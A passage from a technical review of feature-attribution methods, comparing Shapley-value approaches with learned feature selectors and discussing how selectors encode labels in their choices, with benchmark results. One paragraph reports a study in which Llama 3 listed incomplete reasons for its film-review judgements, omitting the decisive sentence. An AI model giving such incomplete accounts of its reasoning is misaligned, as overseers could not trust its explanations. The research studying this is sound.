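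An information score also solves this problem. If we treat the three possible outputs as labels, SHAP-KL gives x1 one bit and x2 zero, and L2X with k = 1 selects x1. The problem comes from averaging the outputs, because 1.25 and 0.75 are equally far from 1 on opposite sides. But information scores don't satisfy the logical conditions in general. For example, SHAP-KL gives the irrelevant feature X3 −0.43 bits in the switch function.

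If a score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant, computing the score also determines whether the feature is relevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about explaining the answers to database queries, points out that determining relevance is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers, so no such score can be computed efficiently in general.

Marques-Silva and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, therefore uses a sample of inputs. A set of features S counts as fixing the prediction if every sampled input that matches x on S has the same output as x. The program estimates the Shapley values by sampling orders in which to add the features. An irrelevant feature still scores zero, but relevance now depends on the sample.

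This shortcut can make the unread feature count as relevant again. Suppose X3, which the model does not read, always equals the exclusive-or of X1 and X2, and the sample consists of real cases. Every case with X3 = 1 then has an output of 1, so {3} appears to fix the prediction. The corrected scores are 1/6 for X1, 1/6 for X2 and 2/3 for X3. If the sample contained all eight combinations, the scores would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Choosing a sample therefore raises the same dispute over whether to include unrealistic inputs.

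Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that gives more weight to the top few features and is close to 1 for matching rankings. They report "essentially no correlation". The average overlap was close to zero for handwritten digits, but about 0.7 for the larger switch function and 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. Low overlap doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two methods compute different things.

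### What the corrected scores leave out

Whether SHAP was ever claimed to measure relevance in this sense depends on what "influence" means in the "no influence" justification that *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* cites against it. The justification didn't define the word. SHAP with marginal removal satisfies the justification if "influence" means that the model reads the feature, but SHAP violates it if "influence" means that the feature helps determine this prediction. The critics have proved that SHAP doesn't measure whether a feature helps determine a prediction, which is useful to know because many users probably assume that it does. They haven't shown that an explanation should measure this.

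The clinic example shows what the corrected scores can miss. Tests A and B are positive, the more accurate test C is negative, and the model gives a 73% chance of disease. If the output is only "disease" or "no disease", the positive results from A and B make it "disease" whatever C shows. C is therefore irrelevant, and the corrected scores are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. But if C had been positive, the chance of disease would have been 99.9%, and a doctor deciding on a risky treatment would want to know that.

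Létoffé and colleagues' definition for numerical outputs can account for such changes by requiring a fixing set to keep the output within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, all three tests are needed to fix the 73%, and each scores 1/3. C then counts as much as A or B, but because corrected scores are never negative, they don't show that C pushes the output in the opposite direction.

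### Fixing sets and selectors

Fixing sets are closer to what L2X looks for than to what SHAP measures. If a model returns a definite label and every combination of feature values can occur, a set fixes the prediction exactly when it is a sufficient subset. The label has probability 1 given x_S only if no values of the hidden features lead to another label. If k equals the size of the smallest fixing set, the selector should therefore return a fixing set, as it does with {1, 2} at (0, 1, 0).

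The two ideas differ if some combinations of feature values never occur. A perfect proxy is then a sufficient subset, but it doesn't determine the output of a model that never uses it. They also differ if the model's probabilities matter. In the clinic example, A and B determine the diagnosis, but they are not a sufficient subset because they imply a 98% chance of disease instead of 73%.

A selector can also leave a small chance that the output differs, but a fixing set can't. Suppose a model copies X1 unless ten other independent fair bits are all 1, when it outputs the opposite. For an input where X1 is 1 and the other ten bits are 0, showing only X1 leaves a chance of about one in a thousand that the output differs. A selector that does this loses 0.0014 bits, so almost any penalty would stop it from adding a second feature. Fixing the prediction requires X1 and any one of the other ten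 bits, which makes all eleven features relevant. The corrected scores still show that X1 matters much more, with 0.91 for X1 and 0.009 for each of the others.

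## Can the choice of features give the answer away?

The theorem behind L2X assumes a predictor that uses only the values of the selected features, but the input to a trained predictor also reveals which features the selector kept. If the selector keeps different features for different inputs, that choice can carry information about the output. Researchers call this encoding. Encoding differs from label leakage, where an explanation made for one class makes that class look too likely.

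When S is the same for every input, the choice carries no information and the best prediction is p(Y|x_S). When S depends on x, the best prediction is p(Y|S, x_S), which also takes the choice into account. A jointly trained predictor learns p(Y|S, x_S) because it gives a lower log loss.

### One feature of the switch function

Suppose L2X with k = 1 explains the switch function, where Y equals X2 if X1 = 0 and X3 otherwise. The selector can keep X2 when X1 = 0 and X3 when X1 = 1. The kept feature then always equals Y, so the predictor only has to repeat the value it receives.

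| Feature shown | P(Y = 1) from the value alone | P(Y = 1) from the value and the choice |
|---|---|---|
| X2 = 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| X2 = 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| X3 = 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| X3 = 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The predictor's loss is zero, so L2X's bound assigns the full bit of information about Y to a single feature. If we show the same feature for every input, it carries at most 0.189 bits. The difference comes from X1, which the selector reads but never shows.

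The inputs (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) differ only in X1. The output changes from 1 to 0, and the explanation changes from "X2 = 1" to "X3 = 0". A reader can't work out why either changed.

A selector with a penalty on each feature can show X1 when Y = 1 and nothing when Y = 0. The predictor can then tell Y from whether it receives a feature, regardless of the value of X1. This scheme also has zero loss, and it uses half a feature on average, compared with two for showing the switch and the feature it selects. It therefore scores better under INVASE's objective, even though it explains nothing.

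The chain rule separates the two cases:

I(S, X_S; Y) = I(S; Y) + I(X_S; Y | S)

When the selector shows X2 or X3, the choice alone gives no information about Y, because X1 is independent of Y, but once the choice is known, the feature's value gives a full bit. When the selector shows X1 or nothing, the choice gives the full bit and the value adds no information.

### What joint training rewards

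In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues proved that these effects extend beyond one small example. Suppose the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty rises with every feature selected. The best jointly trained selector then selects at most one feature. The selector itself classifies the input and encodes the class in the position of the feature it keeps.

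The same trick works when the model's output is uncertain, because each possible selection can stand for a different set of class probabilities. An image of 784 pixels has 307,721 possible selections of two pixels or fewer, so the selection can signal that many different predictions.

Another of their lemmas covers switch features. If the output follows a decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features, the set the selector shows already reveals the branch. Adding the switch then incurs a penalty without improving the prediction, so the best selector leaves it out. In the earlier chest-pain example, the explanation would show the cardiac imaging or the chest X-ray, but never the troponin level that determines which one matters.

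Researchers who extract passages from text to explain a classification have run into the same problem. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which the selector received the label predicted by a classifier that had read the full text. The selector learned to include a full stop in positive examples and a comma in negative ones. Maximising mutual information does not prevent the selector from encoding the label in this way.

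The code can also be subtler than punctuation. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that joint training can bias which passages the selector extracts, so that they correlate with the label even though they have nothing to do with it in the original data. The problem can therefore arise even when the dataset is clean.

### A predictor that never sees the selector's choices

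REAL-X, proposed by Jethani and colleagues, trains its predictor on random subsets of the features. For each training input, it masks each feature independently with probability one half. Because the masking doesn't depend on the input, the pattern of masked features carries no information about the label. The training loss is then an equally weighted average over all subsets, and the predictor minimises it by outputting the true p(y|x_S) for each subset S. The selector learns to choose features that let this predictor predict the label well, with a penalty for each feature it selects.

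In the switch function, showing X2 alone at (0, 1, 0) no longer gives a perfect prediction, so the selector also shows the switch if the penalty is small enough.

EVAL-X uses the same idea to test selectors. It trains a separate predictor on random subsets of features, then measures how accurately that predictor performs with the features a selector chose. If the selector's choice encoded the answer, the predictor's accuracy should fall sharply, because it never learned the code.

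Jethani and colleagues compared four selectors on handwritten digits. One of them, BASE-X, is a control that optimises its selector as REAL-X does but trains the predictor jointly. A classifier given all the pixels was right 97.8% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
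| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with one pixel per image. Under EVAL-X, its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. BASE-X selected few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7, which suggests that it used an almost empty selection as a signal for those digits.

The exact figure for L2X may be inaccurate. EVAL-X was trained on random halves of the 784 pixels, which almost never contain fewer than 300 pixels, so it had no training examples that resembled a one-pixel selection. The conclusion still holds, because one pixel, often from the black background, cannot identify a digit 96% of the time.

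When data has few features, researchers can check EVAL-X directly by training a separate model for each subset of features. They did this on synthetic problems with eleven features, training 2,048 models. EVAL-X slightly underestimated the selectors' performance compared with these models, and REAL-X ranked first under both evaluations.

REAL-X also lost seven points on the digits, although its predictor and EVAL-X are trained in the same way. This may be because the selector learns to exploit the errors of the particular predictor it trains with. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) constructs an extreme case in which two features are pure noise, but a badly trained predictor always outputs 1 when it is given one of them and 0 when it is given the other. A selector can get a perfect score by revealing whichever noise feature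 produces the right answer. Training on random subsets removes the predictor's incentive to learn a code, but the predictor may still have errors that a selector could use as one.

### Finding the switch

The synthetic problems also test the lemma about switches. The sign of the eleventh feature determines which of the other ten affect the label, so a correct explanation always includes that feature. The table shows how often each method included it.

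| Problem | REAL-X | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% |

BASE-X did as badly as the others, so the likely cause is joint training rather than the way REAL-X optimises its selector. In theory the jointly trained methods should never show the switch, but they sometimes did. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training in INVASE and to a k that let L2X select more features than it needed.

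Ordinary measures of accuracy hide the problem. On the first dataset, INVASE's own predictor separated the two labels better than REAL-X's did (an area under the ROC curve of 0.803 against 0.782), but REAL-X did better under EVAL-X (0.774 against 0.740). But about 11% of the features REAL-X selected on that dataset were irrelevant, compared with about 1% for INVASE.

The researchers also trained the four methods on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists then ranked the methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they contained enough information for a diagnosis, with 1 as the best rank. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. REAL-X tended to mark the margins of the heart, which is where a radiologist would look. Its selections therefore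 make sense to experts, though a selection could look sensible and still not be what a network relied on.

### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues define encoding formally, through conditional dependence. For a set of features v with values a, let E_v be 1 if the selector chooses exactly v for the input and 0 otherwise. The selection encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability, Y still depends on E_v given that x_v = a.

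We can apply this to the selector that shows X2 when X1 = 0. Suppose we know that X2 = 1. If the selector chose X2, then Y is certainly 1. If it didn't, then X1 = 1 and Y copies X3, so the probability that Y = 1 is 0.5. The two probabilities differ, so the selection encodes. The 0.75 in the first table is their average.

A selector that shows {1, 2} when X1 = 0 and {1, 3} when X1 = 1 does not encode, because its choice depends only on X1, which the reader can see. A selector also doesn't encode if it always shows the same features, or if it picks them according to random noise, since the noise is unrelated to Y.

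Puli and colleagues used the definition to check earlier tests of explanations, with a version of the switch function in which Y copies the chosen feature 90% of the time. ROAR, a remove-and-retrain test like the one Cai and colleagues examined, gives a high score if the retrained model does badly. Removing X2 when X1 = 0, and X3 when X1 = 1, leaves nothing that helps predict Y, so the encoding selector gets the best possible score. Puli and colleagues say it also gets the best possible score on FRESH, a test that deletes the selected features instead of masking them.

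EVAL-X does better. A selection can reach its maximum score only if p(y|x_S) equals p(y|x) for every input, and then the choice of features adds no information about the label. This property is called weak detection because it doesn't cover selections that score below the maximum. With k = 1 in our switch function, every selection scores below it. The encoding selector scores −0.415 bits under EVAL-X, higher than always showing X2 (−0.811) or always showing X1 (−1), even though EVAL-X's predictor can't use the information encoded in the choice of features.

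REAL-X can therefore encode too, since it optimises the same score. Puli and colleagues trained it on images with two colour patches and two animal pictures, in which the colour determines whether the label comes from the top or the bottom animal. When limited to one patch, REAL-X always selected the relevant animal and never the colour. It was designed to avoid such selections, but the limit on features ruled out anything better.

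### Charging for the code

Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a charge from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average of I(E_v; Y | x_v = a))

The average covers the explanations that the selector produces, and it is zero only if the selection does not encode. For the k = 1 selector it is 0.311 bits, the same amount that X1 adds once X2 is known. With α = 20, the value used in all the experiments, the score falls from −0.415 to −6.6 bits, far below the score of either constant selection.

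The images of colours and animals gave the following results, in natural-log units, where guessing scores −0.69.

| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant animal | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the relevant animal | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A colour patch whose position signals the label | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X prefers showing only the relevant animal to always showing the bottom one, and STRIPE-X reverses the order.

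The small size of the penalty is less reassuring. A drop from −0.41 to −0.87 with α = 20 implies a measured encoding of 0.023 nats, or about 0.03 bits. If the networks recognised every animal perfectly, the encoding would be 0.311 bits, as in the switch function. Some of the gap exists because some animals are hard to recognise, but the test also relies on a trained network to detect the encoding and can miss much of it.

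Puli and colleagues prove that any given encoding selection ranks below every non-encoding one if α is large enough, but selections that encode less require a larger α. At α = 20, the proof covers only selections that encode more than a twentieth of the information the features carry about the output.

STRIPE-X ranks always showing X1, which alone reveals nothing about Y, above showing the feature that Y copied. Whether this ranking is right depends on what we want from an explanation. Always showing X1 is useless but doesn't mislead, whereas showing the copied feature gives a relevant fact but hides why it is relevant.

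Encoding can occur without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge film reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They also asked it to list the words behind its judgement. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the second sentence, which determines which adjective applies. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the −0.69 for guessing. The researchers told the model to list all the words it had looked at, but also to list as few words as possible, so some omissions may reflect the conflicting instructions.

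### Choosing without looking

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) sets a stricter standard, under which the choice of features must reveal nothing about the label or the values of the hidden features. The paper proves that a selector meets this standard exactly when the probability of selecting a set of features depends only on the values of those features.

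This means that if every combination of feature values can occur and the selector must show exactly one feature, its choice can't depend on the input. For the switch function, the best such selector always shows X2 or always shows X3, which gives 0.189 bits. REAL-X's score for the encoding selector corresponds to 1 − 0.415 = 0.585 bits, about three times as much. So in this case, the whole advantage of letting the choice vary with the input comes from encoding.

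With more features, a selector can adapt to the input without leaking if it chooses them one at a time. SUWR, the method Oosterhuis and colleagues propose, picks its first feature without seeing any of the input, then uses that feature's value to decide whether to stop or which feature to reveal next. It can't remove a feature once it has revealed it. In the switch function, it could always reveal X1 first and then X2 or X3, depending on X1's value, which gives the full bit with two features. The selector has to reveal the switch before using its value, so the reader sees it too. Revealing features one at a time is slow when an explanation needs many of them.

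To find out whether other methods leak, the researchers used a problem with ten yes-or-no features, small enough to calculate the lowest error that any leak-free selector could achieve with a given average number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another method, TabNet, achieved lower errors than this, while SUWR did not. TabNet predicted perfectly with two features, although the output depends on all ten.

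### Replacing features with random values

Hide&Seek is meant to keep joint training while making the code unreadable. Ellinson and colleagues trace the problem to the fixed value, usually zero, that marks a hidden feature. Their theorem concerns any feature that affects the output only through the range its value falls in. For example, the output might depend only on whether the temperature is above or below 20 degrees. A selector can then hide the temperature whenever it is below 20, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means cold. The prediction is as good as before, with fewer features shown.

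A selector can therefore hide such a feature at least as often as its most common range occurs, without losing accuracy. For a switch that is equally often positive and negative, this is 50% of inputs. Unlike the lemma of Jethani and colleagues, the result doesn't require the branches to use different sets of features. It also covers numerical outputs.

Hide&Seek replaces hidden values with random ones, so a hidden temperature no longer looks missing. Ellinson and colleagues tested this 20 times on each of three problems with a switch, which were close versions of those Jethani and colleagues had used. INVASE included the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while the median for both Hide&Seek and REAL-X was 100%. INVASE missed almost no relevant features other than the switch. When the researchers counted the switch as found, the share of relevant features INVASE identified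 rose from 83–90% to more than 99%.

INVASE's 51% is close to the theoretical 50%, but the agreement may be partly luck. The theorem shows only that a selector could hide the switch half the time. In these problems the branches use different features, so a selector could hide it every time. In a repeat of the test with correlated features, INVASE's rate ranged from 6% to 84% depending on the strength of the correlation. Hide&Seek stayed above 99% throughout, even though correlations should make random replacements easier to spot.

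Leakage can occur even when the selector makes all-or-nothing choices and the replacements come from the conditional distribution given the kept features. Ellinson and colleagues say it is impossible under these conditions, where filled-in inputs look just like real ones, but the switch function with k = 1 is a counterexample. Suppose the selector again keeps X2 when X1 = 0 and X3 when X1 = 1, and random bits replace the other two features. The filled-in inputs have the same distribution as the originals, and the predictor can't identify the genuine bit. But that bit always equals Y, so Y is certain whenever the second and third bits agree. They agree half the time, and otherwise both values of Y are equally likely. The selection yields 0.5 bits of information about Y, less than the full bit available with a fixed mask but more than the 0.189 bits in any one feature.

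Random replacement restores the selector's incentive to show the switch. Adding X1 to the selection now removes the remaining half bit of loss, so a selector with a small penalty should include it. This is consistent with the experiments.

### Showing only the top SHAP features

Computing Shapley values does not encode the answer in the choice of features. For each input, the calculation covers every subset of features, or a random sample of them, so no selector chooses subsets based on the input, and v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S. FastSHAP fixes the value function before training its network, so the two cannot jointly learn an encoding.

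Showing only the highest scores can introduce encoding. In the switch function, X2 has the highest SHAP score at both (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). By symmetry, X2 ranks first whenever X1 = 0, and X3 ranks first whenever X1 = 1. An explanation that shows only the top feature is therefore identical to the encoding selector's. Puli and colleagues explicitly include cut-off Shapley rankings among the explanations their definition covers.

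On the three problems with a switch, Ellinson and colleagues found that the five features with the highest SHAP scores included the switch about 81% of the time when the features were independent. This is better than INVASE or L2X but worse than REAL-X or Hide&Seek. In the other cases, the switch ranked below the top five. Joint training can't explain this, since SHAP has no jointly trained predictor.

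Showing two features solves the problem in our example. When X2 and X3 differ, the top two features by SHAP score are the switch, X1, and the feature it selects; when X2 and X3 agree, they are the top two. The values of either pair determine Y, so the choice of features adds no information about the output. However, showing two features still fails the stricter standard of Oosterhuis and colleagues. A reader who sees X1 = 0 and X2 = 1, and knows how the ranking works, can infer that X3 = 0, because otherwise X3 would have been shown instead of X1.

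## Which notion does better in benchmarks, and what do the benchmarks reward?

Real predictions have no known correct explanation to check against. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes feature attribution as having "no nontrivial objective ground truth", and notes that researchers commonly test instead whether a method recovers the influential features. Most comparisons of SHAP with selectors therefore use artificial data, where the researchers wrote the formula that generates the labels.

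### Syn1 to Syn6

The usual benchmark has six problems. Each has eleven independent features with a standard normal distribution, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^U), where U depends on only some of the features:

- Syn1: U = X1 × X2
- Syn2: U = X3² + X4² + X5² + X6² − 4
- Syn3: U = −10 sin(0.2 X7) + |X8| + X9 + e^(−X10) − 2.4
- Syn4: the Syn1 formula if X11 < 0, otherwise the Syn2 formula
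- Syn5: the Syn1 formula if X11 < 0, otherwise the Syn3 formula
- Syn6: the Syn2 formula if X11 < 0, otherwise the Syn3 formula

A feature counts as relevant if it appears in the formula that applies to the input. In the last three problems the switch, X11, is always relevant too, so an input in Syn4 has three relevant features if X11 is negative and five otherwise. The true-positive rate is the share of relevant features that a method finds, and the false-discovery rate is the share of its selected features that are irrelevant.

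This definition of relevance matches neither of the two notions. In Syn1, the product X1 × X2 lies within 0.1 of zero for about a fifth of inputs. The label is then close to a coin flip, and showing both features instead of none adds less than 0.002 bits of information about the label. A selector that fully optimised INVASE's objective would select neither feature for these inputs, and the benchmark would count two misses for each input. INVASE actually selects both features for nearly every input, so its perfect score comes partly from not fully optimising its objective. SHAP has a related problem because, if v is the log-odds, the exact scores of X1 and X2 are both close to zero for these inputs, and any spurious effect that the model has learned from noise can outrank them.

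### L2X against SHAP in 2018

Chen and colleagues tested L2X on four earlier versions of these problems with ten features each. They trained a neural network on each dataset and applied every explanation method to that network, unlike in some later comparisons. Each method ranked the ten features for each input, and the researchers recorded the median rank of the relevant ones.

L2X did better than Kernel SHAP on the additive problem, which resembles Syn3, and on a problem with a switch. The two methods tied on the exclusive-or problem, which resembles Syn1. Every method was close to the best possible result on the fourth problem, which resembles Syn2.

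The median rank can hide a missed feature. A perfect ranking puts five relevant features in places 1 to 5, with a median of 3. If a method ranks the switch last and the other four first, the median is still 3. L2X could therefore get the best median rank on the switch problem while leaving out the switch, as later tests found it often does.

According to Ellinson and colleagues, L2X's published code for the additive problem uses a different formula from the L2X paper, with a coefficient of 100 on the sine. That makes one feature's contribution to U vary about eight times as much as those of the other three combined, yet the benchmark counts all four as equally relevant.

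Chen and colleagues also tested L2X on real data. When given only the ten words that L2X selected from each film review, with the rest blanked out, the classifier made its original decision 90.8% of the time. People who saw the same ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of 500 reviews, slightly more than the 83.3% reported for people who read the full reviews. But the 84.4% excludes reviews that people judged neutral from the selected words. In a test on images of the digits 3 and 8, four of the 49 patches were enough to reproduce 95.8% of a network's decisions. These tests show that L2X can work, but Chen and colleagues gave no SHAP results for comparison.

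### The 2026 comparison

For their Hide&Seek paper, Ellinson and colleagues ran both families on all six problems with 10,000 training samples. Each cell below gives the median true-positive rate and then the median false-discovery rate over 20 runs, in per cent.

| Problem | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X | SHAP | LIME | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 64 / 36 | 19 / 81 | 30 / 70 |
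| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 95 / 5 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 |
| Syn3 | 99 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 92 / 8 | 96 / 4 | 43 / 57 |
| Syn4 | 99 / 4 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 72 / 38 | 54 / 51 | 44 / 65 |
| Syn5 | 97 / 3 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 | 74 / 38 | 50 / 54 | 53 / 57 |
| Syn6 | 98 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 | 72 / 28 | 51 / 49 | 53 / 47 |

SHAP beats L2X on every problem, but INVASE and REAL-X generally beat SHAP. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X are all designed to select features that preserve information about the label, so their notion of relevance can't explain the spread in their results (from 30% to 100% on Syn1).

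L2X's result on Syn4 looks like a failure to learn. Picking five of eleven features at random would find 45% of the relevant ones, and L2X found 44%. When Ellinson and colleagues repeated the test with k = 4 and k = 3, L2X found 36% and 27%, the same as random picking would.

L2X did much better in an earlier test. In their 2021 paper on encoding, Jethani and colleagues used the same three switch problems, also with 10,000 training samples, and L2X found 78.5%, 81.1% and 81.0% of the relevant features. The rates for INVASE and REAL-X differ by less than ten points between the two papers, while L2X's differ by about 28 to 35. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X for 1,000 passes through the data, gave its selector an extra layer and tuned k. Tuning k can't explain the gap, since they settled on k = 4 for two of the problems and a smaller k makes it harder to find every relevant feature. The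 likely causes are therefore the network and its training, which took only seconds in the 2026 test.

More data had a similar effect. Ellinson and colleagues ran each method once with a million training samples, and L2X overtook SHAP on the three switch problems. The table gives true-positive rates.

| Problem | SHAP, 10,000 samples | SHAP, 1,000,000 | L2X, 10,000 samples | L2X, 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
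| Syn1 | 64% | 98% | 30% | 100% |
| Syn2 | 95% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Syn3 | 92% | 100% | 43% | 85% |
| Syn4 | 72% | 70% | 44% | 83% |
| Syn5 | 74% | 73% | 53% | 90% |
| Syn6 | 72% | 76% | 53% | 91% |

SHAP's weak result on Syn1 with 10,000 samples is also weak evidence about Shapley values. The selectors learned directly from the labels, whereas SHAP explained a separate set of boosted decision trees. If those trees have not learned the product of X1 and X2 well, accurate SHAP scores will reproduce the trees' mistakes. The problem almost disappears with a million samples.

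Tuning can matter just as much. When Ellinson and colleagues added 89 irrelevant features, INVASE's F1 score on Syn1, which combines the two error rates, was 0 out of 100 with the penalty that ordinary tuning would choose and 100 with half that penalty. SHAP scored 14 and L2X scored 2.

### Errors that more data does not remove

On the switch problems, SHAP stays between 70% and 76% however much data it gets. Its false discoveries come partly from the fixed k of 5, which is too large when only three features are relevant. But even with k = 3, a third of the features SHAP picked on Syn4 were irrelevant.

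The small switch function, where X1 decides whether Y equals X2 or X3, shows a likely reason. The benchmark defines the relevant features as the switch and the feature it selects. SHAP's top two features omit the switch whenever X2 and X3 agree, which is half the time, so even exact scores for a perfect model would find only 75% of the relevant features on average. The match with the range that Ellinson and colleagues measured is a coincidence, but the mechanism is general. A feature on the unused branch affects the expected output as long as the switch is unknown, so SHAP gives it a nonzero score.

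The two notions disagree here, and the benchmark's definition excludes the unused branch. But it doesn't fully favour selectors, because when X2 and X3 agree, an ideal L2X selector could also pick that pair and get half marks, as SHAP does.

### Correlated features and genes

Ellinson and colleagues repeated the six problems with correlations of up to 0.9 between the features, and Hide&Seek had the best average F1 at every level of correlation. They also created artificial labels for real data on Californian housing. Each label depended on longitude and two of the six other features, and longitude, divided into three regions, determined which two.

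| Method | Relevant features found | False discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 97% | 17% |
| INVASE | 84% | 17% |
| REAL-X | 79% | 10% |
| SHAP | 74% | 26% |
| L2X | 52% | 48% |

Credit card records, in which monthly bills and payments are closely related, were harder. Hide&Seek's false-discovery rate rose to between 28% and 39% on the three switch problems. INVASE did better than Hide&Seek on the Syn2 formula, with an F1 of 100 against 67. This test did not include SHAP or L2X.

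When features are correlated, the benchmark penalises selectors for choosing proxies. If the formula uses last month's bill and a selector picks this month's instead, it may lose almost no information about the label, but it scores one miss and one false discovery. This scoring suits methods meant to find the formula's inputs, but not methods meant to find the most informative features.

The breast tumour data have no formula to recover. Ellinson and colleagues used measurements of 100 genes in 572 tumours of four types to rank the genes by average importance. SHAP put ESR1 first (0.695) and CCNB2 second (0.402), well ahead of the third gene (0.212). Hide&Seek and REAL-X chose the same top two, and INVASE chose them in reverse order. Earlier studies had linked both genes to breast cancer.

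Neither gene was in L2X's top ten, which began with PENK and BIRC3. But L2X selected its top-ranked gene for 64% of the tumours and its tenth for 58%, with standard errors of about five percentage points, so the order within its top ten is mostly noise. The other methods' agreement is better evidence, since it spans both families. It still doesn't establish which genes any of the models used, because a gene known to matter in the disease can be redundant in a particular model.

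### Tests that keep the prediction

Another kind of test, which needs no known formula, gives a model only the selected features and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as Chen and colleagues did with film reviews. This is close to what a selector is trained to achieve. If the test hides features the same way the selector's training did and scores by log loss, no other choice of k features can beat an ideal selector's. SHAP's top k features can do worse even when every SHAP score is exact, for example because they include two copies of the same feature.

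The advantage can disappear when the test hides features differently. Vo and colleagues explained predictions of income and of university admission, keeping about half the features and setting the rest to their averages. INVASE's selections preserved 81.9% of the income predictions and 91.0% of the admission predictions, while LIME's preserved 86.6% and 93.0%. INVASE had learned to select features for its own predictor, but the test used the original classifier.

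Vo and colleagues also compared their method AIM, which is trained partly to maximise mutual information, with two Shapley-based methods on images of 784 pixels. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference image to the image being explained. The table shows how often the classifier kept its prediction when all but the highest-scoring pixels were set to zero.

| Images and pixels kept | AIM | Integrated gradients | Kernel SHAP |
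|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 200 | 96.2% | 99.1% | 67.3% |
| Digits, 400 | 97.3% | 99.5% | 67.3% |
| Clothing, 200 | 90.7% | 92.9% | 52.3% |
| Clothing, 400 | 97.6% | 94.4% | 62.8% |

Kernel SHAP does very badly here, but integrated gradients comes from the same theory and has the best result in three of the four rows. Kernel SHAP has to estimate 784 scores from a sample of subsets, and its result for digits was identical with 200, 300 and 400 pixels. Its bad results seem more likely to come from a poor approximation than from a fault in the Shapley value.

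The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that tests based on removing features have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness to a model. If a classifier was trained only on full reviews, its decision on a review with ten words and 390 blanks may reflect the blanks. The baseline score is also high. If half the reviews are positive and the classifier labels a blank page negative, showing it no words reproduces about half of its decisions.

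### Tests that add up the scores

SHAP should have the advantage when a test checks whether scores add up to changes in the output. One such test, Sensitivity-N, removes n random features at a time and measures the correlation between the drop in the output and the total score of the removed features. To apply it to a selector, we can give each selected feature a score of 1 and the others 0. For the switch function at (0, 1, 0), this gives:

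| Features removed | Drop in probability | Total SHAP score | Total selector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| X2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1 |
| X3 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 2 |
| X1 and X3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 |
| X2 and X3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

When we remove two features, SHAP's correlation is 0.96 and the selector's is 0.87. When we remove one, SHAP's is 0.97 and the selector's is 1. The Shapley values are the best additive fit only under Kernel SHAP's weights, so they are not guaranteed to have the highest correlation for any particular number of removed features.

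Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, found a much more surprising result. Their method, InputIBA, adds noise to an image and looks for a mask that lets through as little information about the image as possible while preserving the prediction. On photographs from the ImageNet dataset, InputIBA had the highest correlation of all the methods once the test removed more than 100 pixels. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, did relatively badly.

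Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against treating the Shapley value as the ultimate solution to attribution. Their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that two approximations perform badly on large images. Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for the individual input pixels of such a network to see whether they would do better.

Their other tests show that the form of an explanation can affect its score. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels from small photographs and retrained the network, InputIBA did slightly worse than two methods that produce smooth maps, but about as well once they smoothed its map. They also measured how much of each explanation fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object, and InputIBA scored 0.476 against 0.183 for DeepSHAP. If a network recognises a boat by the water around it, an accurate explanation would score badly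 on that measure.

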